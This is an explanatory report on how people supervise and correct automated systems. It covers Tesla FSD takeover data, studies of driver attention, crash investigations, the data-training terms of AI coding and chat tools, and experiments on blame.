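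In the same study, the researchers also found some evidence that takeovers reflect how the car was driving. They fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over, then used it to simulate how a person would have handled the approach before the takeover. Takeovers were more likely when the car was closing in faster, relative to the remaining distance, than the simulated human would have been. This is consistent with drivers intervening when the car brakes later than they would. But the recordings came from people who had installed openpilot, a third-party driver-assistance system that also logs factory systems, and these enthusiasts may supervise differently from other drivers.

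### The volunteers' tracker

The FSD tracker has much less data than Tesla. In 2025, Electrek used the tracker's data to report 342 miles between critical disengagements for FSD version 13.2.9, compared with more than 500 for related versions. The 342-mile figure came from 40,000 miles of driving, or about 117 critical disengagements, so a few volunteers with difficult commutes could change it noticeably.

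In 2026 the tracker seemed to show a much larger decline. Version 14.1 had reached 9,300 city miles per critical disengagement, but by June the figure for version 14 as a whole was about 1,950 miles. Roth, a blogger who downloaded data on 387 volunteers, attributes most of the drop to the small number of early drives. When a version has had only one critical disengagement, a second one soon afterwards roughly halves its score. Among the 17 volunteers with usable data for both versions 13 and 14, the share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points. This suggests that performance did not collapse, but 17 people are too few to establish that it improved.

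Roth also reports that 76% of volunteers' records for version 14 contain no critical disengagement, and concludes that the software has become too reliable for the measure to work well. The 76% figure is doubtful because Roth counts a missing value as a volunteer who never had a critical disengagement. Such a volunteer should have a score of 100%, so some of the 76% may have no data.

Roth then compares the tracker's figures with those of Waymo, a robotaxi company. Waymo had reached roughly 30,000 city miles between disengagements when it removed its safety drivers, and Roth projects that Tesla will match that around 2031. However, the tracker relies on volunteers' opinions of what was critical, while Waymo's figure comes from reports about professional test drivers. Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's AI team, has set a higher target for unsupervised driving: critical interventions should be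 as rare as human drivers' collisions, or about one per 700,000 miles. That may be stricter than it sounds, because some critical interventions, though nobody knows how many, would not have ended in a crash if the driver had done nothing.

The tracker's score will also rise faster than the software's reliability if volunteers pay less attention as FSD improves.

### Tesla's question after a takeover

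Since 2023, drivers have been able to send Tesla a voice message after taking over from FSD. A touchscreen prompt also requested a reason, but it disappeared after a few seconds. In late April 2026, an update kept the prompt on the screen until the driver answered. Electrek reports that Tesla did not announce the change and added it to the release notes only afterwards.

The first version of Tesla's FSD intervention screen offered four reasons for an intervention: preference, comfort, critical and other. Tesla soon changed "comfort" to "discomfort" and replaced "other" with "navigation", because users had no good way to report a bad route. It also moved the question, which had covered controls such as the climate settings. Tesla North's *Tesla Refines FSD Intervention Screen with Slicker, Less Obtrusive Design* quotes a tester who liked being able to answer when he was ready, though he still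 could not dismiss the question.

Several drivers told Electrek's editor that none of the four options described what had happened, so they tapped any one to clear the screen. Ro (2026) repeats the claim in *Tesla implements an undismissible feedback window when intervening FSD* but credits another outlet, so it may not be independent confirmation. Drivers can also send an empty voice message by pressing the microphone button twice. Nobody outside Tesla knows how common either habit is.

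Requiring drivers to answer reduces the error from missing answers but adds error from random ones. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 interventions are critical. When answering is voluntary, drivers explain half of the critical interventions and a tenth of the others, always truthfully. When it is compulsory, everyone answers, but three in ten drivers choose one of the four buttons at random.

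| | Answers | Labelled critical | Share of answers | Truly critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | 140 | 50 | 36% | 50 |
| Compulsory | 1,000 | 145 | 14.5% | about 78 |

The compulsory question gives a much better estimate of how common critical interventions are, since the true share is 10%. But nearly half of the answers marked critical are wrong, so it is worse for choosing individual training clips. If Tesla knew how many answers were random, it could correct the total, but it would still need other evidence of which clips were mislabelled. The correction would also fail if hurried drivers tended to tap the nearest button rather than a random one. An empty voice message does less damage than a random tap, because engineers can recognise it as a missing answer.

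The labels could still be valuable, because without them, taking over to avoid a pedestrian and taking over to choose a different lane can look alike in the log. A driver who presses "preference" tells Tesla that the software may not have made a mistake. However, Electrek objects that the question appears just when the driver should be watching the road. The takeover data supports this objection, since the danger in a closing gap often peaks about a second after the system disengages.

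### Priority for prominent drivers

Tesla has not always treated its customers' data equally, according to current and former employees. Business Insider interviewed more than a dozen of them in 2024, nearly all anonymously. Electrek's *Tesla insiders say Elon optimized Full Self Driving routes for himself influencers* (2024) summarises their account, in which employees meticulously examined images and clips from Musk's cars and gave "VIP" treatment to data from prominent drivers, such as YouTubers, when looking for faults to fix.

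If the account is accurate, a fault on a famous driver's route was more likely to reach an engineer than the same fault elsewhere. The software could then improve most on the roads that appear in popular videos, and the videos would make it look better than it was for other owners. The employees described how staff reviewed data, so their account doesn't establish that training gave prominent drivers' interventions a higher reward or penalty. The account also covers only the period up to 2024, before Tesla's most recent versions.

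### Are drivers watching the road?

Two groups of researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied drivers using Autopilot, Tesla's earlier system, and came to very different conclusions.

In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Lex Fridman and colleagues examined 18,928 disengagements in cars that had covered 323,384 miles, 34.8% of them on Autopilot. Annotators watched the recordings for "tricky situations" and judged whether the driver had responded in time. In *MIT Study*, a Slashdot reader, Rei, summarizes the results for 8,682 such situations. Drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6% and reacted promptly in 4.5%. None responded late or missed the problem, and the remaining 4.9% fell into another category. The researchers concluded that these drivers had remained vigilant.

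The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* argues that the study falls well short of showing that concerns about Autopilot are unfounded. One reason is that the researchers started from disengagements, so a driver who never noticed a problem and left Autopilot on would not appear in the sample. The finding of zero missed problems is therefore much less reassuring than it looks. The study is better evidence that drivers who intervened usually did so early.

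In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (2021), Alberto Morando and colleagues recorded where drivers looked in 290 non-emergency cases of a driver switching Autopilot off on a highway. Glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on. ScienceAlert reports that 22% lasted more than two seconds, compared with 4% in manual driving. Drivers also looked less often at their mirrors and side windows. According to *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements* (2022), the average glance became 0.3 seconds longer.

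At 70 miles per hour, a car travels more than 60 metres in two seconds. But CleanTechnica's *MIT study on Tesla Autopilot users highlights eye patterns* (2021) points out that a driver who looks away from the road for longer than that is not necessarily distracted. She may have looked ahead first and seen an empty road.

Another study by Morando and colleagues, *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, followed 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing highway traffic. Immediately after they switched Autopilot on, they looked down or at the centre of the dashboard more often, and hands-free driving increased by 32%. The change came too soon to be the result of fatigue from long monitoring. They seem to have treated switching Autopilot on as permission to do something else.

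### A month with the same car

In one study of how such habits develop, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, lent a Tesla Model 3 for a month to each of 14 people who had never used partial automation. They learned how the car's attention reminders worked and answered them faster, so fewer reminders escalated in the second half of the study. But over the month they also triggered more first reminders, spent more time on other activities and looked away from the road more.

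These drivers had learned how long they could look away before the car warned them and how quickly they had to respond, so a count of serious warnings would have wrongly suggested that they were becoming more careful. With only 14 drivers and no comparison group, the study cannot establish how common this is, but it is a good reason not to use warnings as the only measure of attention.

An earlier field trial by IIHS and MIT found a similar change. After a month with Volvo's Pilot Assist, drivers were more than twice as likely to use a phone or take both hands off the wheel as they had been at the start.

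Drivers' beliefs also differ between systems. In a 2022 IIHS survey of about 600 regular users, 53% of those with General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. None of these cars could drive itself. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving on approved highways, which may explain some of its users' confidence. People who want a self-driving car may also be more likely to buy one that advertises hands-free driving.

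### Why the studies disagree

The two MIT teams measured different things. Differences between drivers are probably not the main reason they disagree, since both teams used a long-running MIT project that recorded people in cars with partial automation. If a driver checks her phone on a clear road and looks up well before a junction, Fridman's annotators would correctly record an anticipated problem, and Morando's would correctly record a long glance.

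Autopilot's frequent problems may also have kept drivers alert. In Fridman's data, a tricky situation led to a disengagement about once every 13 miles on Autopilot. For version 14, the FSD tracker shows one critical disengagement about every 1,950 miles, which is 150 times rarer. "Tricky" is a looser term than "critical", so the real difference is smaller. Still, the laboratory results on rare faults suggest that people who were vigilant when problems came every few miles might not be when weeks pass between them.

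The IIHS studies show how drivers' behavior changes over time, which the other results mostly leave out. A month is long enough for drivers to learn what they can do without triggering a reminder, but too short to show how they respond when an update makes the car much better.

### Tesla's evidence on attention

Tesla submitted its European safety file to support requests for exemptions from the rules on driver-assistance systems. One study in the file covers 513 million lane changes that FSD made in North America between October and early December 2025. In 2.5% of them, the car had prompted the driver within the previous seven seconds to look at the road or put her hands on the wheel. Tesla takes this as evidence that drivers were highly attentive.

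The sample is enormous, but it measures warnings rather than attention. A driver who stares ahead while thinking about work may trigger none, and the IIHS drivers had learned to manage their warnings. Tesla also gives no comparable rate for manual driving. The 2.5% still amounts to about 13 million of the 513 million lane changes, and in some three million of those, the car had specifically warned the driver to look at the road.

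In a second study, on North American highways, Tesla's monitoring system detected 0.44 fatigue events per 1,000 miles with FSD and 1.34 in manual driving. FSD may well make driving less tiring, but people may also use it at different times of day than they drive manually. If the detector relies partly on how a person steers, it will also have less evidence of fatigue when the car is steering.

In a third study, Tesla measured where people looked during the five seconds before a lane change. Before moving right, 91.8% of drivers using FSD made at least one relevant check, compared with 81.4% in manual driving. Before moving left, the figures were 92.4% and 90.7%. The drivers were employees in Tesla's European test cars, not owners, although Tesla says that demonstration drives with other people gave consistent results. Tesla also counted a look at the car's screen as a relevant check, whereas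 Morando and colleagues counted looks at the centre of the dashboard as glances away from the road. Tesla's choice is defensible because the screen can show useful camera images during a lane change, but it makes the two results hard to compare.

### Tesla's collision rates

The most important part of the file compares collisions in North American customers' cars. Tesla calls a collision major if an airbag or similar restraint deployed. The table gives major collisions per million miles from January to October 2025. The manual group consists of Teslas with safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

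| Road | FSD | Manual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | −45% |
| Arterial | 0.144 | 0.459 | −69% |
| Urban collector | 0.383 | 0.760 | −50% |
| Local | 0.597 | 0.999 | −40% |

Tesla counts a collision against FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact. The rule is fair because it includes crashes in which the driver took over at the last moment.

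Tesla cautions that drivers choose when to use FSD. The comparison separates results by road type but not by traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. If owners prefer to drive themselves through snow or roadworks, the manual group will have more collisions for that reason alone. Tesla therefore describes the results as associations, not as estimates of FSD's effect. The FSD group also contains only cars with Tesla's newer computer, Hardware 4, while the table's manual group is not limited to those cars.

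Another of Tesla's results suggests that such differences matter. During highway lane changes, minor collisions were 99% rarer with FSD than in manual driving, while major collisions on highways were 45% rarer overall. The two measures cover different kinds of collision, but some of the gap may arise because people make a larger share of their lane changes in heavy traffic or in a hurry than FSD does.

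Tesla also compares FSD with an estimated US average. This is weaker evidence, because the government data does not divide collisions by road type in the way Tesla needs. Tesla therefore assumes that the share of collisions that happen on highways is the same for all cars as for its own manually driven ones.

The year-on-year figures are more useful for judging supervision. In the invented example of the two versions, drivers intervened less and more errors went uncaught. Tesla says that disengagement rates have fallen, and between 2024 and 2025 the rate of minor collisions with FSD fell by about 40% on each type of road other than highways, while the rate for manually driven Teslas changed little. If drivers had relaxed enough to outweigh the improvement in the software, one would expect collisions to rise.

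The pattern is less clear on highways, where drivers go long stretches with nothing to correct. Minor collisions fell by 6% and major ones rose by 17%, but either change could be due to chance. The collision rates also measure the driver and the software together, so they don't show how often the driver prevented a crash, or how many errors went unnoticed because no other car was nearby.

### Owners and company drivers

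None of these collision rates come from European customers. The file's European evidence on FSD comes from Tesla's trained drivers, who covered about a million miles with the system and had no collisions that Tesla attributed to it. European owners driving Teslas manually on the same mix of roads would be expected to have about one major or minor collision in that distance, with about a one-in-three chance of having none. Tesla's trained drivers also drove nearly two million miles manually without a collision, so their skill may explain this record as much as the software does.

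On the fixed routes in six cities, Tesla scored a manoeuvre as a failure if the safety driver had to take over to keep the car safe or within the law. FSD passed 99.2% of tests at intersections, 97.5% at traffic lights and 92.9% at stop signs, and Tesla classified none of the failures as safety-critical. A failure at one traffic light in 40 would be serious in an unsupervised car. In these tests, a professional who knew the route and expected difficult situations was ready to correct the car, but an owner driving home from work may not be.

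### The Autopilot recall

Crash investigations cover the cases that a study of successful takeovers misses. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after Teslas had hit stopped emergency vehicles. In 211 of the 956 crashes it reviewed, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. NHTSA found 59 crashes in which the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten.

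NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them a software update with more prominent warnings, additional checks and a suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the update worked, because more cars had crashed. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

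These crashes prove that some drivers failed to supervise, but they don't show how often this happens. NHTSA started from crashes, and Fridman and colleagues started from disengagements, so both samples leave out errors that led to neither a crash nor a disengagement.

The regulator has since turned to FSD. In October 2024, it opened an inquiry into about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later, it opened another into 2.88 million cars over traffic violations, including running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. According to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), the second inquiry began with 58 complaints and reports covering 14 crashes and 23 injuries. It started as a preliminary evaluation, the stage before NHTSA decides whether to pursue a recall.

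In July 2026, NHTSA closed a four-year-old inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The agency has opened nearly 50 special investigations of individual Tesla crashes since 2016, as The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reports. One concerns a Model 3 that hit a house in Texas in June 2026 and killed a woman inside. Early reports said the car was using driver assistance. Investigators later found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). A record that a system was on may therefore be weak evidence of who was controlling the car's speed.

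### Phones and hands-free driving

Nearly every US state bans texting while driving, and a person supervising a Level 2 system is still the driver under those laws. In December 2025, Musk nevertheless wrote that the latest version of FSD would allow drivers to text, depending on the surrounding traffic. He was describing what the car's monitoring system would permit, and texting is still illegal under those laws. A more permissive system also changes the data, because the same behaviour produces fewer warnings.

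No US federal rule requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel of a Level 2 car, and several manufacturers sell hands-free systems for highways. Europe regulates this more closely. Tesla has requested permission to stop asking drivers to keep their hands on the wheel whenever the car can monitor them visually, on all types of road. It has also asked for FSD to be allowed to start a lane change or other manoeuvre even if the car has just warned the driver to pay attention.

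A hands-on rule does not guarantee a response, as the test-track crashes showed. But a driver who is texting has to look up, understand the situation and reach for the wheel before she can correct anything. If the car recovers first, the log will contain no intervention.

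## What users agree to and what they receive

A company can't train on every correction it records, because some users refuse permission and some contracts forbid it. Terms of service are good evidence of what a company has reserved the right to do with corrections, but weaker evidence of what it actually does, since it may collect data it never uses.

### GitHub's 2026 policy

Until spring 2026, GitHub said it did not train on data from any Copilot plan, a developer recalls in Classmethod's *I checked the settings since interaction data from GitHub Copilot Free/Pro/Pro+* (2026). In March, GitHub announced that from April 24 it would train on data from the individual plans (Free, Pro and Pro+) unless the user opted out.

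The Copilot data includes prompts, the code around the cursor, comments, file names, movements between files, thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and suggestions that the programmer accepted or modified. A modified suggestion is unusually informative because it pairs Copilot's version with one the programmer preferred.

GitHub does not train on private code "at rest", meaning code that is simply stored on its servers. But Copilot has to read private code while its owner is working on it, and GitHub may train on what Copilot reads unless the owner has opted out.

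People who had already refused to let GitHub use their data for product improvements stayed opted out. For everyone else, under GitHub's terms of service, an opt-out applies only from the day they make it and covers only the inputs and outputs of the AI features. A separate licence lets GitHub and its affiliates, including Microsoft, train on content that users post, such as public code, without paying them. GitHub may also share Copilot data with its affiliates, but not with outside AI companies for their own training.

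In the European Economic Area and the UK, GitHub relies on "legitimate interest", according to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*. This legal basis lets a company use personal data without asking first, as long as people's rights do not outweigh its interests. Users can object afterwards.

GitHub's policy excludes Copilot Business and Enterprise customers and any code in enterprise-owned repositories. ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy* reports that students and teachers are also exempt.

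GitHub had first tried the idea on Microsoft's own staff, adding their interaction data to training for about a year. It reports that acceptance rates rose in several programming languages but gives no figures. Given the weaknesses of acceptance rates as a measure, this is modest evidence that customers' data will produce a better assistant.

### Other companies' terms

The table compares the terms for individual users.

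| Product | Training on a user's data | How long the company keeps it | What a rating releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Yes, unless the user opts out | Indefinitely for some chats | Nothing for training after an opt-out |
| Cursor | The user chooses at sign-up | No published period | No separate rule |
| ChatGPT | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes the chat, with exceptions | The whole conversation |
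| Claude | The user chooses | Five years with training, 30 days without | The whole conversation |
| Tesla | Video only if the owner agrees | No fixed period | Unclear for answers after a takeover |

GitHub (2026) announced in August that it would merge Copilot's web chat, mobile chat and cloud agent. Cornelißen (2026), in *Copilot-Umbau*, noticed that GitHub would also start storing these chats permanently, from late September at the earliest.

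Cursor lets users control training on their data with a setting called Privacy Mode. When it is off, Cursor may store and train on their code, prompts and editing actions, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. Teams have Privacy Mode on by default, and an administrator can stop members from turning it off, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*.

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave Claude's existing users until October 8, 2025, to decide whether to allow training on their data. They had to choose in order to keep using Claude after that date. The pop-up somewhat favored consent. TechCrunch reported at the time that it had a prominent "Accept" button and a much smaller training switch that was already on.

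Ratings are an exception to the training opt-outs of both ChatGPT and Claude. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out clicks thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, according to its page *How your data is used to improve model performance*. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years after a rating and may train on it, although it first removes the link to the user's identity. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms, points out that this applies even to people who have refused training in their settings. If someone discusses her health with a chatbot for an hour and then marks down one clumsy sentence, the company may train on the whole conversation.

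Anthropic does not train on business customers' conversations by default, but it may use a conversation that an employee rates thumbs-down, unless the organisation has disabled ratings. OpenAI also excludes business data from training by default. According to its help page, organisations that build on its models can enable a feedback button that lets a member share the conversation up to that point, including uploaded files.

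### How contracts shape the sample

When a contract excludes a group of users, the model learns from the habits of those who remain. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a coding assistant can offer a risky suggestion. Business programmers are 60% of users and accept it 15% of the time, because colleagues will review their code. Half of the individual users are careful and accept it 20% of the time, and the hasty half accept it 50% of the time. Careful users also opt out more often, at 60% compared with 20% of hasty users. The last column uses Cursor's simplified reward for Tab, which breaks even at a 25% acceptance rate.

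| Whose reactions the company uses | Acceptance rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 23% | −0.02 |
| Individual users' | 35% | +0.10 |
| Individual users' who have not opted out | 40% | +0.15 |

A model trained only on the permitted data would learn to show the suggestion, whereas one trained on everyone's data would learn to hold it back. The company would then sell the model trained on the permitted data to the businesses whose reactions it had left out. Weighting the data can't fix this, because the excluded programmers can never appear in it. The company could still find the problem by testing the model with business customers before release, if their contracts allow it.

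The bias could also run the other way. Businesses may have deadlines that make their programmers hastier than hobbyists, and people may opt out because they value privacy rather than because they code carefully. Employers' rules also affect whose code is collected. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy*, for example, bars staff from using personal Copilot plans on the university's code unless they have switched off training and obtained written approval. Copilot's training data therefore probably contains relatively little institutional code, whether or not the programmers who write it are careful.

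With chatbots, the rating exception worsens the bias from voluntary ratings. If a user has opted out of training, the company can use only the conversations she rates, so it learns from her only when she is pleased or annoyed enough to rate one.

The size of the remaining group probably depends on the default. In a 2003 experiment by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, 82% of people agreed to be organ donors under an opt-out default, 42% under an opt-in default, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. Data sharing is a different decision, so these percentages don't apply to it, but the experiment is a good reason not to assume that everyone who leaves a setting alone is a willing contributor.

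### The case for calling it labour

The media theorist Tiziana Terranova argued in *Free Labor* (2000) that much of the internet's value came from unpaid people who built websites, improved software and kept discussions going. Many enjoyed the work, but she thought they could still be exploited. One of her examples was America Online, where seven of about 15,000 volunteers asked the US Department of Labor in 1999 to investigate whether the company owed them back wages.

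In 2014, Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi coined the word "heteromation" for systems in which companies rely on people to do essential tasks for little or no pay. Supervised driving fits this description fairly well, because the driver has to catch the car's mistakes. Her takeovers may also help the manufacturer build a car that can drive without supervision.

In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra, Jaron Lanier, Glen Weyl and two colleagues propose that companies treat users' data as labour and pay for it. They argue that companies instead treat data as capital, a by-product of consumption that belongs to whoever collects it. Payment would give people a reason to supply better data. One user has no bargaining power, so they suggest that organisations similar to trade unions could negotiate on behalf of many users.

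Payment might help with some of the problems described in earlier sections. A driver paid for accurate answers would be less likely to tap a random button. But the payment would have to depend on accuracy, because paying for each correction would reward drivers for taking over needlessly.

### Replies, and three people to test them on

Defenders of current practice can reply that users make corrections mostly for their own benefit. A programmer deletes a bad suggestion because she doesn't want it in her program, and she would delete it even if nobody recorded the deletion. This is a good reply to the claim that corrections take extra effort, but it doesn't settle who should profit from them, since a correction that takes no extra effort can still be worth money to the company that collects it.

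Users as a group gain from better products, but a programmer receives the improved model whether or not she contributes, and her own data makes almost no difference to it. The shared benefit could justify asking everyone to contribute, but it gives each individual little reason to agree, which may be why GitHub prefers an opt-out to an opt-in.

Contributing data can also expose users to security risks. In autumn 2026, an attacker copied records of coding sessions that Cursor had shared with an outside supplier, and used passwords and keys found in them to reach some of Cursor's internal tools. All the records came from sessions without Privacy Mode, which Cursor was allowed to use for training. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* reports that fewer than 0.05% of users without Privacy Mode were affected.

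The last reply is that users can decline. How far it holds depends on the person.

A Tesla owner steers around a pedestrian for her own reasons, but when the car then prompts her to say why she intervened, her answer mainly helps Tesla. She pays for the software and can't dismiss the prompt, so all three replies are weak here, and "labour" seems a fair description. It takes very little time, about an hour a year at two takeovers a day and five seconds an answer. A "skip" button would be a more sensible remedy than a wage, and Tesla would also get fewer random answers.

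GitHub promises that Copilot users who opt out of having their data used for training keep all the same features, so people on the free plan don't have to provide data in exchange for the service. It is hard to say that GitHub exploits a free user who knows about the setting and leaves it on, but a user who doesn't know about it can decline only in theory. Paying for Pro or Pro+ doesn't change the default, while a business contract does provide an exemption. This difference supports the argument about bargaining power, although businesses also have confidential code and legal duties that would make them insist on different terms.

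A pedestrian filmed by a car has no contract with its maker. Tesla relies on legitimate interest for the footage from its own test cars. It offers people the right to object or have information deleted, but warns that these rights may be limited because it doesn't collect the footage in a way that identifies anyone. Other products also take in bystanders' data. If a programmer who has opted out of Copilot training shares a private project with a friend who hasn't, her code can enter the friend's session. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* mentions a separate "Non-User Privacy Policy" for people whose information reaches Claude without their having an account.

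The labour argument doesn't apply to the bystander, because she has done no work. The replies to that argument apply even less, since she corrected nothing and had no setting to change. She may eventually benefit from safer cars, but her main interest is in not being hit by an unfinished one. A contract between the driver and the carmaker can't protect that interest, so protecting it falls to public regulation.

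### Rules on testing with customers

China has put unusually direct limits on testing driver assistance with customers. In April 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology summoned the country's carmakers, less than three weeks after three people died in a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance shortly before it crashed. The ministry publicly told carmakers to test their systems thoroughly, define the systems' limits and stop exaggerating in advertisements. Reuters, which saw a transcript of the meeting, reported that the ministry went further and barred them from using remote updates to test and improve driver assistance in customers' cars without official approval. That would end public trials in which thousands of owners try an unfinished version.

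In September 2025, the ministry published a draft mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems, planned to take effect in 2027. Its requirements included driver monitoring and system tests on tracks and roads.

Such rules restrict releasing new versions more than collecting corrections. A carmaker can still record takeovers from a finished system and test the retrained model in simulation, as Ren and colleagues did. But if every update needs approval, it can't release updates as rapidly as Cursor does.

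In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles and don't need approval for each update. The regulator steps in when it suspects a defect. Tesla could therefore let customers use Full Self-Driving on public roads for years while labelling it a "beta", a label it dropped in 2024. European regulators must approve a system before its maker can sell it, which is why Tesla compiled its safety file.

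For most software, the contract sets the rules for testing. GitHub warns that its beta features do not go through the same security checks as the rest of the service, and that people use them at their own risk. If they suggest improvements, GitHub receives a permanent, free licence to use the ideas. Under its separate licence for pre-release software, GitHub does not train language models on a customer's inputs or outputs without written instructions. This default protects customers more than the default for individuals using the finished Copilot.

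The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, offers a model for stronger consent. When companies test certain high-risk systems outside the laboratory, such as software that screens job applicants, they must generally get informed consent from the people involved, who can withdraw at any time. These rules were not written for driver assistance or ordinary coding tools.

### What a contract can't establish

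Clicking "accept" is poor evidence that a user understood the terms. In a study by Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, 543 students signed up for a fictitious social network, and 98% missed clauses that included handing over their first-born child as payment. Users of AI products have also been confused about their terms and settings. A DeleteMe writer admits, in a guide to the privacy settings of the AI coding tool Cursor, to having allowed training by accident. On OpenAI's forum, a user who had disabled training asked whether the thumbs buttons meant OpenAI was using the conversation anyway, and the replies did not settle the question (o.auth, in *Thumbs up/down appear = Conversation used for training?*). These anecdotes don't show how common such confusion is. Researchers would have to ask a representative group of users what they believe they have agreed to.

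Contracts are also poor evidence of what corrections are worth. GitHub could estimate the total value by training one model with users' data and one without, then comparing what customers would pay for each. Dividing that value among users would be harder. Removing any one programmer's data would leave the model practically unchanged, so by that measure each programmer's corrections are worth nothing, but removing everyone's data might make the product noticeably worse. The free licence in the terms doesn't settle which measure is right, because users accepted it without negotiating.

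## Blame in experiments, courts and official investigations

Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that users who fail to correct an AI system may get more than their share of the blame when somebody gets hurt. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system that she barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, blaming that person protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", whether or not anyone intended it.

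Elish developed the idea of the moral crumple zone from a few well-known accidents and their press coverage, which can show that such blame occurs but not how common it is. If she is right, people will still blame a supervisor who had little chance to prevent the harm, and will blame the machine and its maker less because a person was supervising. She is wrong if people blame supervisors less when they have less control, and blame the maker more instead. A driver who had ten clear seconds to brake but was watching a film is not a moral crumple zone, however harshly people judge him, because he could have prevented the crash.

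### Imagined crashes

Awad et al. (2020) asked Americans about fictional cars that had killed a pedestrian. In the main studies, each car had a main driver and a second driver whose job was to watch and step in. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In one story, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver did nothing, so both made a mistake. Participants rated the drivers on scales from 0 to 100.

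When a human and a machine shared the car and both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more in all five studies. (In the first three, the figures combine ratings of blame and of causing the death.)

| Study | Participants | Story | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Choice between hitting one person and five | 3.6 |
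| 4 | 375 | Mock newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US | Mock newspaper article | 2.6 |

The gap almost disappears in the last study, which is the best guide to public opinion. The machine scored about 66 and the human about 69. People blamed drivers more than cars, but the difference is easy to overstate.

The first study offers stronger evidence that people blame a machine less when a human is also involved. A machine that drove towards the pedestrian scored 68 when the second driver was also a machine, but 57 when the second driver was human, although it had done the same thing in both cases.

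In another story, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. Participants mostly blamed whoever had swerved, human or machine. The first study's regression predicts that a human monitor would score about 85 for a fatal takeover and about 76 for a fatal failure to take over. Awad and Levine worry that drivers could learn to avoid blame, for example by leaving a mistake uncorrected after the machine has overridden them. Companies would then receive fewer corrections in the cases where drivers were unsure. This is speculation, though, and a driver with a second or two to react probably isn't thinking about blame.

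### Does the chance to act matter?

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people blame a driver less for a crash if the driver was poorly placed to take over. They gave each of 250 people with driving licences one of five stories in which a car suddenly signalled its driver to take over, but the driver failed to and crashed. Depending on the story, the driver had been paying attention, looking for a podcast, reading the news, wondering about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

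Participants understood that the distracted drivers were less able to avoid the crash, but blamed them about 10 points more than the attentive driver. They blamed the car about 65 points less than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points less. They blamed a driver whose mind had wandered about as much as one who had chosen to read the news. Their views of how able the driver was to avoid the crash had no measurable effect on how much they blamed the driver.

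This supports Elish, but distraction is an awkward way to vary drivers' ability to react, because people also regard it as a fault. A cleaner experiment would compare two attentive drivers, one with half a second to react and one with ten seconds. Most participants had rarely or never driven a partially automated car, so they may not have known how hard it is to keep monitoring one.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) more directly varied people's chance to act, although they asked people to judge their own responsibility. Their 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Software let them choose from six, four, two or one of the possible actions, and in the last emergency every action led to a crash. People with one option felt less responsible than the rest, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. People with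 one option did not hold the developer more responsible than the others did.

A coding agent's permission prompt also offers two options, so a programmer may feel responsible for approving a command even if the prompt gave her too little information to judge it. Faas and colleagues call a choice that can't prevent harm a "pseudo-choice" and argue that it shouldn't count as human oversight.

Other experiments suggest that observers consider how much control a person has when the difference is obvious. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2023), in *Human and machine drivers*, found that people held the human less responsible as the car became more automated, partly because they thought the human had less control. This counts against the strongest version of Elish's idea. Observers may understand that a more automated car leaves a person less to do, but overlook how supervising it gradually weakens attention.

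When a machine alone makes a mistake, people can blame it more than they would a human. Peng Liu's team found this for crashes of partially automated cars, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 participants who read about the same driving mistakes by humans and machines also blamed the machines more. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found that when humans and machines acted independently of each other, blame depended on which of them had broken a norm. Humans therefore seem to attract extra blame mainly when they share a task with the machine or supervise it.

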